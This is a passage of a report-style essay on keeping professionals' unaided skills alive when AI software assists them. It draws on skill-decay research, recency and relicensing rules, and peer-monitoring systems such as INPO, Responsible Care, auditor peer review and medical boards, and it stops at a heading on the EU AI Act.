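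This pattern agrees with a broader review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998), which combined studies of how well people retain trained skills they do not use. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and skills that depend on accuracy faster than those that depend on speed.

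Three landings in 90 days may therefore do more to preserve a pilot's manual skills than the skills most at risk. Reading a scan is almost entirely a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, but radiologists who read with software may not lose the skill as quickly as Arthur and colleagues' review would suggest. The people in that review had stopped using the skill altogether, while these radiologists still look at scans all day. They are closer to Casner's pilots, and what they retain may depend on how hard they think about each scan before accepting the software's answer.

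### How many hours are enough?

No one seems to know how many hours of practice licensing rules should require. Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, reviewed the research for Ahpra and found no objective evidence for any minimum number. The closest they found was a reference to an unpublished 1994 study of Texas nurses, which reportedly found more errors leading to disciplinary action among nurses who returned after more than four years away.

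Studies have found that performance declines within six to 18 months of training in a high-risk procedure, and within four to 12 months for resuscitation. The loss is steepest at the start. Experience offers some protection. In one comparison, experienced surgeons retained most of what they had learned in a keyhole surgery course 18 months later, while novices had returned to their original level. These studies were mostly small and concerned demanding procedures, so they may not apply to simpler work. If the findings are roughly right, though, a rule that allows absences of two or three years would let practitioners lose much of their skill before anyone checked.

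The most direct evidence on returning practitioners comes from an American study of 62 doctors who entered a return-to-practice programme. Fifteen were ready to practise with little or no further education, 43 needed a structured course, and four needed to repeat hospital training. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse. These proportions may not hold for all returning doctors, since those who enter such a programme may have more problems than others, but the finding supports assessing people after a long break.

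Regulators have responded to this uncertainty by setting very different minimums. The limbic's *Board proposes new test for doctors returning to practice* reports that British Columbia requires doctors to practise for 960 hours in three years. That is more than twice the usual Australian minimum. Ahpra acknowledges that no good evidence supports the amount it proposes, but argues that practice from up to five years ago may not be what the public considers "recent" and may raise the risk from faded skills. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP, 2026) supports the new minimum as a balance between safety and flexibility. The Australian Psychological Society (APS) objects that little research supports any threshold of hours as a measure of competence.

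ANMF makes the same objection for nurses and adds that the change would fall hardest on part-time staff, carers and people returning from parental leave. It says that return programmes are scarce in most of the country and that employers are reluctant to take on nurses with conditions on their registration. As a union, it has an interest in keeping the requirement low, but these problems are real, and Ahpra's consultation paper does not estimate how many practitioners would fail the new test. The objection that the new test lacks evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the existing rule of 450 hours in five years has no better support. Anyone who proposed a minimum number of unaided scans for radiologists would face the same lack of evidence.

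### Experience without improvement

Decades of continuous practice may not be enough to maintain a doctor's knowledge and quality of care. In *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations that compared doctors' years in practice, or their age, with their knowledge or the quality of their care. In 32 of them, doctors with more years did worse on every outcome. In another 13, they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Only two evaluations found that doctors with more years did better on some or all of the outcomes.

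This need not contradict the pilot studies, because the two kinds of study measured different things. Haslbeck and Hoermann looked at how much pilots had flown recently, while Choudhry and colleagues looked at how long ago doctors had started practicing, and many of those doctors were presumably still seeing patients every week. Much of the research on doctors also measured knowledge of current recommendations or how closely doctors followed them. A doctor who learned a treatment well in 1975 and kept using it would score badly once the recommended treatment changed, without having forgotten anything.

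The review suggests that an hours rule can miss an important problem, because a busy doctor with outdated knowledge would easily pass. It doesn't show that doctors get worse as they gain experience, since older doctors also trained in a different era. Outdated knowledge would be a bigger problem for a professional body that wanted to preserve the ability to catch software's errors, because the errors change whenever the software does, and practice on last year's errors might not help much.

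### Hand flying that nobody counted

Aviation regulators noticed the loss of unaided skill long before hospitals used AI. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed to an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more hand flying in training and ordinary flights. It reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a government and industry working group also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

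Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA had recommended more practice but, as Gan and Gan recount, was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

The technology to close this gap largely existed. Airliners' flight recorders register whether the autopilot is on, and many airlines already analyse flight data for safety. But pilots and their unions accept that analysis mainly because airlines agree to keep it confidential and not to use it for discipline. A regulator that wanted to count each pilot's hand flying would have had to renegotiate that agreement. Hospitals would face a similar problem if they used software logs to check how often each radiologist worked unaided.

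Since then, the FAA has made some manual practice compulsory, mainly in simulators. In late 2013 it issued a training rule, which airlines had to follow by 2019, that requires pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, and recovery from an upset. The agency repeated and expanded its advice on manual flying in 2017, and its 2022 advisory circular on flight path management recommends that airlines adopt policies that give pilots chances to practise. Neither the advice nor the circular sets a legal minimum of hand flying on passenger flights.

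The older recency rule has a related weakness. It requires three takeoffs and landings but doesn't specify how much of them the pilot must fly by hand, and the pilot may do all three in a simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* reports that relief pilots on international routes, who rarely get to land, have long renewed their status in simulators. By contrast, *Pilot qualifications*, a section for smaller commercial operators, counts only takeoffs and landings that a pilot in command made as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls." That phrase excludes landings by the other pilot. It is less clear whether it also excludes the autopilot, and a licensing body that meant to exclude automation would need to say so explicitly.

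### Does retesting improve doctors' work?

If counting practice is difficult, a regulator could test people instead. American internists, who specialize in adult medicine, provide two natural experiments because their certifying board changed its policy in 1990. Internists certified before the change kept their certificates for life, while those certified afterwards had to renew them every ten years by passing an examination and completing other requirements. Doctors certified a year or two apart, on either side of the change, therefore had similar training but different obligations.

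In a 2014 JAMA study, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared the Medicare patients of internists certified in 1989 with those of internists certified in 1991, looking mainly at hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. When the 1991 group had to start renewing their certificates, these admissions did not change significantly compared with the 1989 group's. The annual cost of care per patient grew by about $167 less in the 1991 group, around 2.5%. Several of the researchers worked for the certifying board, which had an interest in a favourable result, but the finding on admissions was not favourable.

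In the same issue, John Hayes and colleagues compared 105 internists at four veterans' hospitals, 71 with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime certificates. They found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control. The study was small, and the hospitals' electronic reminders about routine care may have reduced the effect of doctors' own knowledge on the results.

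These studies cast doubt on the idea that periodic examinations noticeably improve ordinary care, but they are less informative about oversight. Preventing a hospital admission depends on the patient, the clinic and the pharmacy as well as the doctor, while catching a wrong reading depends mainly on the person who looks at the scan. Neither study measured how the doctors worked without their usual aids. A later comparison by Gray and colleagues found that internists who maintained their certificates did somewhat better on several measures of routine care than those who let them lapse. However, conscientious doctors are probably more likely both to renew and to provide good care.

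Britain renews doctors' licences through appraisal rather than examination. Since the end of 2012, doctors have had to discuss their work with an appraiser every year, using evidence such as feedback from patients and colleagues. About every five years, a senior doctor recommends whether the General Medical Council should renew their licence. A group of universities that evaluated the system for the council reported in 2018 that it had made regular appraisal far more common. Doctors disagreed about whether it improved their practice, and the evaluators could not isolate a clear effect on patients. Nils Gutacker and colleagues later found that senior hospital doctors in England became more likely to stop practising after the system began, but could not tell whether the doctors who left were the weaker ones.

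An appraisal can identify a doctor who gets repeated complaints, but it is unlikely to reveal that a well-liked radiologist can no longer spot a subtle tumour without software, because neither her patients nor her colleagues see her work unaided. Revalidation for British nurses has a similar limit. Every three years, another person confirms that the nurse has met the requirements, but NMC's *What is revalidation* says the process is not an assessment of fitness to practise. In July 2026 the regulator proposed to double the number of nurses whose records it verifies and to choose them at random (NMC, 2026). This would make false claims about practice riskier but would not measure skill.

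### Do hours worked with AI count?

Work done with the help of software almost certainly counts as practice under today's health rules. Ahpra's draft *Registration standard Recency of practice* (2026) defines practice as any role in which people use their professional skills and knowledge, including management, research and policy work. The NMC also counts managing teams and teaching. A nurse can therefore stay registered without treating a patient, and it would be odd to exclude one who treats patients with the help of software. Australian doctors can qualify by working full-time for four weeks in one registration period, according to the Medical Board of Australia's *FAQ*. A radiologist could meet that requirement even if software had marked every scan before she looked at it.

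These definitions are broad for good reasons. They let people move between jobs, and they serve Ahpra's stated purpose of keeping an adequate connection with the profession. AI-assisted work does maintain that connection, because it keeps a radiologist up to date with new diseases and treatments and teaches her where the software tends to fail. A colleague who refused to use the software might lose touch with the field in a different way.

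A regulator cannot safely treat the same hours as evidence of oversight capacity, because unaided skill can decline in someone who works every day, as it may have done among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. The simplest solution is to count AI-assisted hours towards the general requirement and set a separate requirement for unaided work. The regulator would then have to define unaided work. A radiologist who studies a scan and records her own conclusion before looking at the software's has done the skilled part herself. If she sees the software's marks first and agrees with them, she may have practised very little. The software can log whether she recorded her conclusion before seeing its marks.

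The line between work done with AI and work done without it is much harder to draw in other jobs. A programmer's editor may suggest the next few words, explain an error and write a whole function in the same hour. A lawyer may read an AI-generated summary before drafting an argument herself. No log could reliably sort these hours into aided and unaided, and a rule requiring one would mostly generate paperwork. In such fields it would make more sense to set aside particular tasks to do without AI, or to test the skill directly.

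Regulators have barely begun to address whether AI-assisted work should count as recent practice. The NMC plans to include the safe use of AI in its new code of conduct, but the changes it announced to revalidation do not cover which hours should count. Ahpra mentions rapidly changing practice as a reason to require more recent experience, but its broad definition of practice would let AI-assisted work supply all of that experience.

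### Four ways to require practice

A professional body that wanted to preserve unaided skill could count hours of practice, require unaided work, require simulator practice or test people. All four have precedents, but people can comply with any of them without keeping the skill.

| Requirement | Main cost | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the field | Record-keeping, audits and the loss of some part-time staff | Hours in which AI does the skilled part, or in jobs that never use the skill |
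| Work without AI | Slower work, and missed errors if nothing checks it afterwards | Choosing easy cases, or working carelessly because software will check |
| Practice on a simulator | Realistic cases, equipment and time away from work | Familiar exercises that people learn by heart |
| A test of unaided skill | A large, secret supply of cases with known answers | Cramming, or concentrating in the test but not at work |

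Counting hours is the cheapest approach and does the least to protect unaided skill. It makes sense where the main danger is a long absence from practice, as with a nurse returning after five years, but much less sense where the danger is constant help from a machine.

A badly designed rule requiring work without AI can harm patients. Suppose a region has 200 radiologists who must each read 200 scans a year with the software switched off, and that 2% of scans show a serious abnormality. If radiologists find 80% of these abnormalities alone and 88% with software, they would miss 64 more a year under the rule. Having them read each scan first and then check it against the software would avoid nearly all of that harm. If this added three minutes a scan, each radiologist would spend ten more hours a year. Some might rush the first reading because they knew they would see the software's result,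 so the hospital would have to compare those first readings with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

Simulators are better for practising rare emergencies, which may not come up in ordinary work for years. Main and Anderson describe a trial in which people who had an extra simulation session four months after training in children's resuscitation retained more of the training at eight months. There were only 12 people in each group, and those who got the extra session had more experience to begin with. In another study they reviewed, regular assessments of surgeons taking time out for research reduced their errors in following set procedures, but not in deciding how to approach the operation. Someone who overrules software needs the judgement to choose an approach, so a simulator should present unfamiliar problems.

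Testing comes closest to measuring what a licensing body cares about, but a fair test of an individual has to be long. Suppose a radiologist working without software catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases. If she is tested on 100 cases with errors and 100 sound ones, Gan and Gan's estimate of the test's precision implies that her true detection rate at that level of false alarms could be from about 31% to 69%. The range is wide because she would raise only about five false alarms, too few to show whether she is perceptive or just quick to flag cases. With 400 sound cases the range narrows to about 38% to 62%, but at two minutes a case the test would take almost 17 hours. Such a test can identify someone far below a high standard, but it is a poor basis for taking away a licence over a small decline or for measuring how much skill she has lost since last year.

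The rules for reactor operators combine these methods. Besides their quarterly shifts, operators take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Gan and Gan suggest that people who check automated work could have a similar arrangement, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. Combining the methods closes some loopholes, since a test can expose careless practice and regular practice makes cramming less useful. It is hard to tell how much each part contributes to nuclear safety, because all American power plants follow the same federal rule.

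The supervised return also depends on there being colleagues who are still in practice. A lapsed reactor operator can work his 40 hours because other operators at the plant can supervise him. But if ten hospitals adopted the same software and all stopped unaided reading, their radiologists would fall out of practice at about the same time, and few people in the region would still be qualified to supervise their return.

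## Case studies and disciplinary records: peer monitoring and graduated sanctions

Federal rules set how much practice an American reactor operator needs to keep a licence, but the companies that run the reactors also inspect one another. They began doing so soon after an accident in 1979, and their arrangement is probably the closest modern equivalent of Valencia's farmers watching each other's gates. Its members are employers, who decide how much training and practice their staff get, so it avoids the main weakness of professional bodies that govern only individuals.

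### Why the operators began to watch one another

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling water. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the incident would have been minor without human failures. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, the commission called the operators' training "greatly deficient." Even senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to handle such confusing circumstances.

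Kemeny's commission wanted stricter federal rules, but it also told the industry to set and enforce its own standards. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, adds that the commission called for accredited training for operators and their immediate supervisors. In December 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

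Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain why companies that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident agreed to inspections after it. They realized that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a well-run company in California had a reason to care whether operators in Pennsylvania stayed awake on shift.

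Hospitals have less reason to police one another, because a missed tumour at one rarely damages the reputation of the rest. That might change if many hospitals used the same software and it failed publicly.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in about 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other power companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and a week or two writing its report. It looked at maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators handle simulated events, so it saw some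 of their skill directly.

By these figures, the companies lent staff for short periods about 220 times a year, in addition to the longer loans. Like the Philippine irrigators, they contributed labour as well as money. They also benefited, because visiting inspectors learned from the plants they saw. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that some 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010.

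INPO also evaluates the companies' training programmes. An accrediting board can then accredit a programme, put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a programme meets federal training requirements, so a company that lost it would also face scrutiny from the regulator.

After each inspection, INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and shows them the grades for every site. The head of a company with a 4 must explain it on the spot. A plant that gets a 5 has to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, the president congratulates only the plants with a 1, roughly 40% of them.

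The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also charges less for plants with the best grades. It requires companies to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no company had ever left INPO. The insurer came close to making membership compulsory, which medieval guilds needed a town government to do.

INPO does not publish its grades of plants. It meets the NRC four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the inspections are tough enough.

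### Peach Bottom, step by step

INPO's best-known test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and co-owned with other power companies. The sequence below follows the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group critical of the industry.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO | Found "clear evidence of declining performance" |
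| January 1986 | INPO's president | Wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until he personally acknowledged the need for change |
| June 1986 | NRC | Fined the company $200,000, twice the original amount because of its record |
| March 1987 | NRC | Ordered both reactors to shut after operators were caught asleep on duty |
| January 1988 | INPO's president | Condemned the company's reorganization plan because it kept the same managers in key jobs |
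| February to April 1988 | Philadelphia Electric | Lost its president and then its chairman |
| August 1988 | NRC | Proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators |
| April 1989 | NRC | Allowed the plant to restart |

INPO saw the decline early, but its private warnings did not stop it. More than two years passed between its first finding and the shutdown. The NRC was inconsistent. According to Three Mile Island Alert, in the same month that the NRC fined the company, the agency's annual report described the plant's operators as well qualified and positive about safety.

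The National Commission says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. The chronology makes that less certain, because the immediate reason for the order was the operators' conduct. INPO clearly had more influence once the plant was shut, because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart, and a damning judgement from the rest of the industry made permission much harder to get.

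The shutdown itself was the most expensive penalty, with a cost that a company spokesman put at $300 million, 240 times the proposed fine. Operators' skill was also part of the problem. In October 1988, a year and a half into the shutdown, INPO found that they still needed more simulator training to respond properly to some events.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved. INPO's figures in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* show that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven.

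It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules on training and control rooms after the accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) describes the new inspection system that the NRC introduced in 2000 to fix weaknesses in the old one. Financial incentives also mattered. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that plants' operating performance rose by about 10% when states deregulated electricity and a few companies bought up many reactors.

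High output is also a poor measure of safety. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The evidence supports little more than the National Commission's conclusion that INPO "does appear to have helped."

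INPO's influence also depends on a regulator willing to act. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. INPO and the NRC remain close. INPO wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Ho Nieh, listed as the NRC's chairman in its *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), was on loan to INPO from a power company when the president nominated him to the commission in 2025.

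Such moves bring expertise to the regulator and don't show that it is lenient, but they make it harder to treat the two as independent checks. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category. Either excellent plants or undemanding inspectors could produce that result.

### Chemical companies without an iron fist

Chemical companies tried something similar with fewer penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so every company suffered. In 1989 the American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It had six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

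The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but set no target for how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and nobody outside had to check it. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

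King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. For each plant, they estimated the emissions expected from its size and line of business, then measured how far its reported emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large synthetic-fibre plant with a small one that bottled industrial gases.

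Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than those that did not. They also improved more slowly, relative to others in the same line of business. This is surprising because dirty plants in general improved faster than clean ones.

Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a company could truthfully advertise large reductions while doing no better than competitors outside the programme.

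King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performance. If every member displays the same badge and outsiders cannot see what each one does, a poor performer can benefit from the reputation that others earned. Executives pressed laggards to improve at industry meetings. The National Commission cites an analysis that attributes much of the programme's success to this pressure, but the emissions data contain no evidence that it was enough.

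The chemical and nuclear companies had much the same motive, since both feared that one company's accident would hurt its whole industry. But there were far fewer nuclear companies, they competed less, and the NRC backed INPO with its power to close plants. The chemical association had no such backing from a regulator, and competition law limited the penalties it could impose.

It later added some outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing new management systems and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes need outside coercion, impartial evaluation and a forum for changing the rules. Together, these requirements are close to several of Ostrom's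 principles.

### When auditors reviewed auditors

Auditors check whether companies' accounts are honest, and peer review is meant to check the auditors. From 1977, American accounting firms ran a programme in which another firm reviewed each member's work every three years. Firms chose their own reviewers, and the largest firms reviewed one another. Reviewers looked at a firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits, but audits that had led to lawsuits went to a separate committee. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, supervised the programme. In 2000 the profession refused to pay for a special review the board wanted into whether the large firms were independent of their clients.

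The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. About a month later, the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean peer review report. Critics pointed out that none of the largest firms had ever failed a peer review.

An audit firm has reasons to be lenient when it reviews a rival, even though exposing a bad audit could win it the client. A firm that condemned another could expect a hostile review in return, and all of them would suffer if the public lost faith in audits. INPO reduces this problem by including permanent staff in every review team and by sending its reports to a regulator when there is serious trouble.

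Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that accounting firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after bad ones, so clients evidently found the reports informative. Clients seem to have learned something from the programme about the many smaller firms, but it failed with the few firms whose mistakes could do the most damage.

In 2002 Congress gave the job to the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its own staff inspect the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. As a mild first step, it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

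Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors, mostly weaker ones, left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Their exit is good for audit quality but leaves fewer firms to train new auditors. Outside inspection has not ended evasion. Staff at KPMG, one of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

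### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, helps explain why INPO had more influence than the chemical association. It proposes that regulators arrange their responses as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because most cases should end there. The levels above it are warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally revocation. A regulator moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm reforms.

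Ayres and Braithwaite's argument for starting with mild measures resembles Ostrom's. Punishing firms that meant to comply makes them resentful and legalistic, while relying on persuasion alone lets cynical firms take advantage. They add that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator can impose a severe penalty, and they call such a regulator a "benign big gun."

The firm in the earlier example gains 88 a year by automating junior work, and inspectors catch it every two and a half years on average. If the first catch brings a warning, the second a fine of 100 and the third only another warning, the firm is about 560 ahead after seven and a half years, ignoring interest. If the third instead brings a suspension that costs 2,000, the firm is about 1,440 behind. A firm that expected the suspension would probably stop automating junior work before it was caught a third time.

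The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter too. A regulator that can only give advice or revoke a licence will hardly ever revoke one, because that is too harsh for ordinary lapses, and firms will know this. Responsible Care had nothing between friendly help and expulsion. INPO and its partners used letters, grades, embarrassment in front of other chief executives and higher insurance premiums as intermediate sanctions.

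The pyramid works only if a regulator meets the same firms repeatedly and notices when they break the rules, and some harm happens too quickly for a series of warnings. Expertise declines slowly enough for warnings to work, but it takes years to rebuild if they fail. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators who negotiate with firms in private would grow too friendly with them. They wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as regulators and take part in the negotiations. INPO prevents this by keeping its grades secret.

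### A colleague with a list of complaints

Hospitals have built a similar pyramid for individual doctors. Gerald Hickson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee found that about 3% of doctors accounted for half of the malpractice risk and 35–40% of the complaints that patients made without being asked, as HealthManagement (2017) reports. Vanderbilt's programme uses the complaints to find these doctors before they are sued. Its main steps, from Vanderbilt Center for Patient and Professional Advocacy's *PARS Process* and the federal health-quality agency AHRQ, are these:

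1. Hospital staff record complaints from patients and families, and the Vanderbilt centre classifies them and gives each doctor a risk score.
2. The centre identifies the doctors with the highest scores, generally the top 3–8% of a medical group.
3. A trained colleague, called a messenger, visits each of them in private with the complaints and a comparison with other doctors.
4. The messenger returns with updated figures to show whether the doctor has improved.
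5. If the doctor hasn't, hospital leaders take over. They can require a plan for improvement and eventually take disciplinary action.

The messenger does not judge the doctor or propose a solution. HealthLeaders reports that the programme warns messengers against trying to fix the problem. Many of the doctors do not know that they attract more complaints than their colleagues, so telling them may be enough.

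James Pichert and colleagues followed 373 high-risk doctors at 16 American medical centres. Between 2005 and 2009, 178 messengers visited these doctors to give them feedback. Nearly all the doctors (97%) took it professionally. Risk scores improved by at least 15% for 64% of the doctors, stayed about the same for 19% and got worse for 17%. AHRQ PSNet's *An intervention model that promotes accountability* (2013) summarizes the study.

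These figures show that doctors will confront colleagues and that the colleagues will usually listen, but not how much the visits helped, because nobody randomly assigned some high-risk doctors to go without one. The programme selects doctors when their scores are unusually high, and such scores tend to fall even without a visit.

If 1,000 doctors were all equally likely to attract complaints and averaged five a year, about 32 of them would get ten or more in a given year by chance, averaging nearly 11. The next year the same 32 would average five, and a messenger who had visited them would seem to have cut their complaints by about half. Real doctors differ in their risk, and the Vanderbilt Center for Patient and Professional Advocacy says that current high risk predicts future high risk, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Hospitals could measure the effect of the visits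 by delaying them for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

The programme has spread even without such a trial. VUMC News' *Regional hospitals adopt Vanderbilt Health professional accountability programs* (2025) reports that some 300 hospitals and physician groups have used it. The patient complaints it collects would be of little use for protecting unaided skill, because they are mostly about rudeness and poor communication, and a radiologist may never meet the patients whose scans she reads. A companion system collects reports from co-workers, who are better placed to notice a colleague who accepts whatever the software suggests, though they would have to know what the colleague had missed.

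### What medical boards do with repeat offenders

The state medical board sits above the hospital and controls the doctor's licence. Its sanctions typically escalate from a private letter of concern to a public reprimand, a fine, required training, probation, suspension and finally revocation. A board can skip steps, and a doctor who commits a serious crime may lose the licence at once.

The rate at which American doctors are disciplined varies widely by state. John Harris and Elena Byhoff (2017) compared medical boards' disciplinary actions from 2010 to 2014 and found annual rates from about two per 1,000 doctors in Massachusetts to about eight in Delaware. Doctors' behaviour probably doesn't vary that much between states, so much of the difference must come from the boards' laws, budgets and willingness to act. A low rate of discipline is therefore no evidence that a profession's members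 are behaving well.

Discipline often fails to prevent further problems. Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred (2007) followed doctors whom American boards had disciplined in the 1990s. About a fifth of those with a moderate or severe sanction received another within the next few years, a far higher rate than for doctors with no earlier sanction. In Australia, Marie Bismark and colleagues (2013) found that 3% of doctors accounted for 49% of formal complaints, and that a doctor with five earlier complaints was about six times as likely to receive another as a doctor with one.

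Boards punish the worst offenders most heavily and watch them more closely afterwards, so we would expect to see more repeat offences among them even if each sanction did some good. Their higher rate of repeat offences therefore doesn't show that sanctions don't work. In the records, a doctor's disciplinary history is a good guide to whom to monitor, though most disciplined doctors did not reappear during the years studied.

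Information also gets lost between levels of oversight. In 2011 the advocacy group Public Citizen examined 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their right to practise there. For 55% of them, no state board had taken any action. Some of the cases may have been too minor for a board to act on, but a doctor who loses that right at one hospital can often move to another. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, a severe problem at a plant reaches the chief executives, the insurer and the regulator.

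Disciplinary boards mostly punish misconduct. Katie Elkin and colleagues (2011) reviewed 485 cases in which Australian and New Zealand tribunals disciplined doctors. Sexual misconduct was the main issue in about a quarter, and illegal or unethical prescribing in about a fifth. Poor care also appeared often, but usually after harm or a complaint had revealed it. A board that waits for complaints will learn very little about a gradual loss of skill that good software conceals.

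### Has an employer ever paid for letting skill decline?

These systems differ most in who does the checking and in what a persistent offender stands to lose.

| System | Who checks | What a persistent offender can lose | Does anyone observe skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Permanent staff and experts from other companies | Reputation, cheap insurance and, through the NRC, the right to operate | Yes, on simulators |
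| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company, by itself | Membership, in theory | No |
| Auditors' peer review | A rival firm that the auditor chose | Clients, mostly for smaller firms | Partly, from a sample of finished audits |
| Vanderbilt's programme | Complaints staff and trained colleagues | The right to practise at the hospital | No |
| Medical boards | Investigators, mainly after a complaint | The licence | Occasionally, when a board orders an assessment |

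The comparison suggests that peers are good at noticing problems and explaining them to one another, but need someone else who can impose serious penalties. It rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than the laboratory findings that fines work best when they support an existing agreement. The two are consistent, though, since INPO's members agreed on standards, met every year and left the heaviest penalties to the NRC.

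The penalties at Peach Bottom were for bad management and inattentive staff, not simply for a loss of skill, and the need for simulator training emerged later. A clearer case came in 2001 at Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant north of New York City, where four of the seven control-room crews failed their annual requalification tests. The NRC treated this as a fault in the company's training programme and issued a "yellow" finding, the second most serious of its four grades, which brings extra inspections.

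Holding the employer responsible for its staff's results avoids unfairly penalizing a radiologist whose hospital never let her practise. It is also more reliable than judging individuals, because the combined results of many people are better evidence of a training programme's quality than one score is of a person's ability. The penalty was mild, but it came before any accident and was based on a direct test.

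Accounting regulators have also fined employers over competence tests. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because hundreds of its staff had cheated on training tests over several years. The fine was for dishonesty and poor supervision, so it would not have applied to a firm whose staff did badly without cheating.

In medicine, the closest equivalent is the accreditation of hospitals' training programmes for junior doctors. The accrediting body can put a weak programme on probation or close it, as it did with the University of New Mexico's neurosurgery programme after a 2019 decision. This penalizes an employer for training people badly, but a hospital that trains nobody has no training accreditation to lose and can keep hiring specialists trained at other hospitals.

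## Applying commons rules to AI: legal duties, proposals and a worked design

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will soon require organizations that use AI for high-risk purposes to assign competent people to oversee it. This will give hospitals a separate reason to care about their staff's skill. Unlike most licensing rules, the duty falls on the employer, but an employer can meet it by hiring people trained elsewhere.

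### What the AI Act requires

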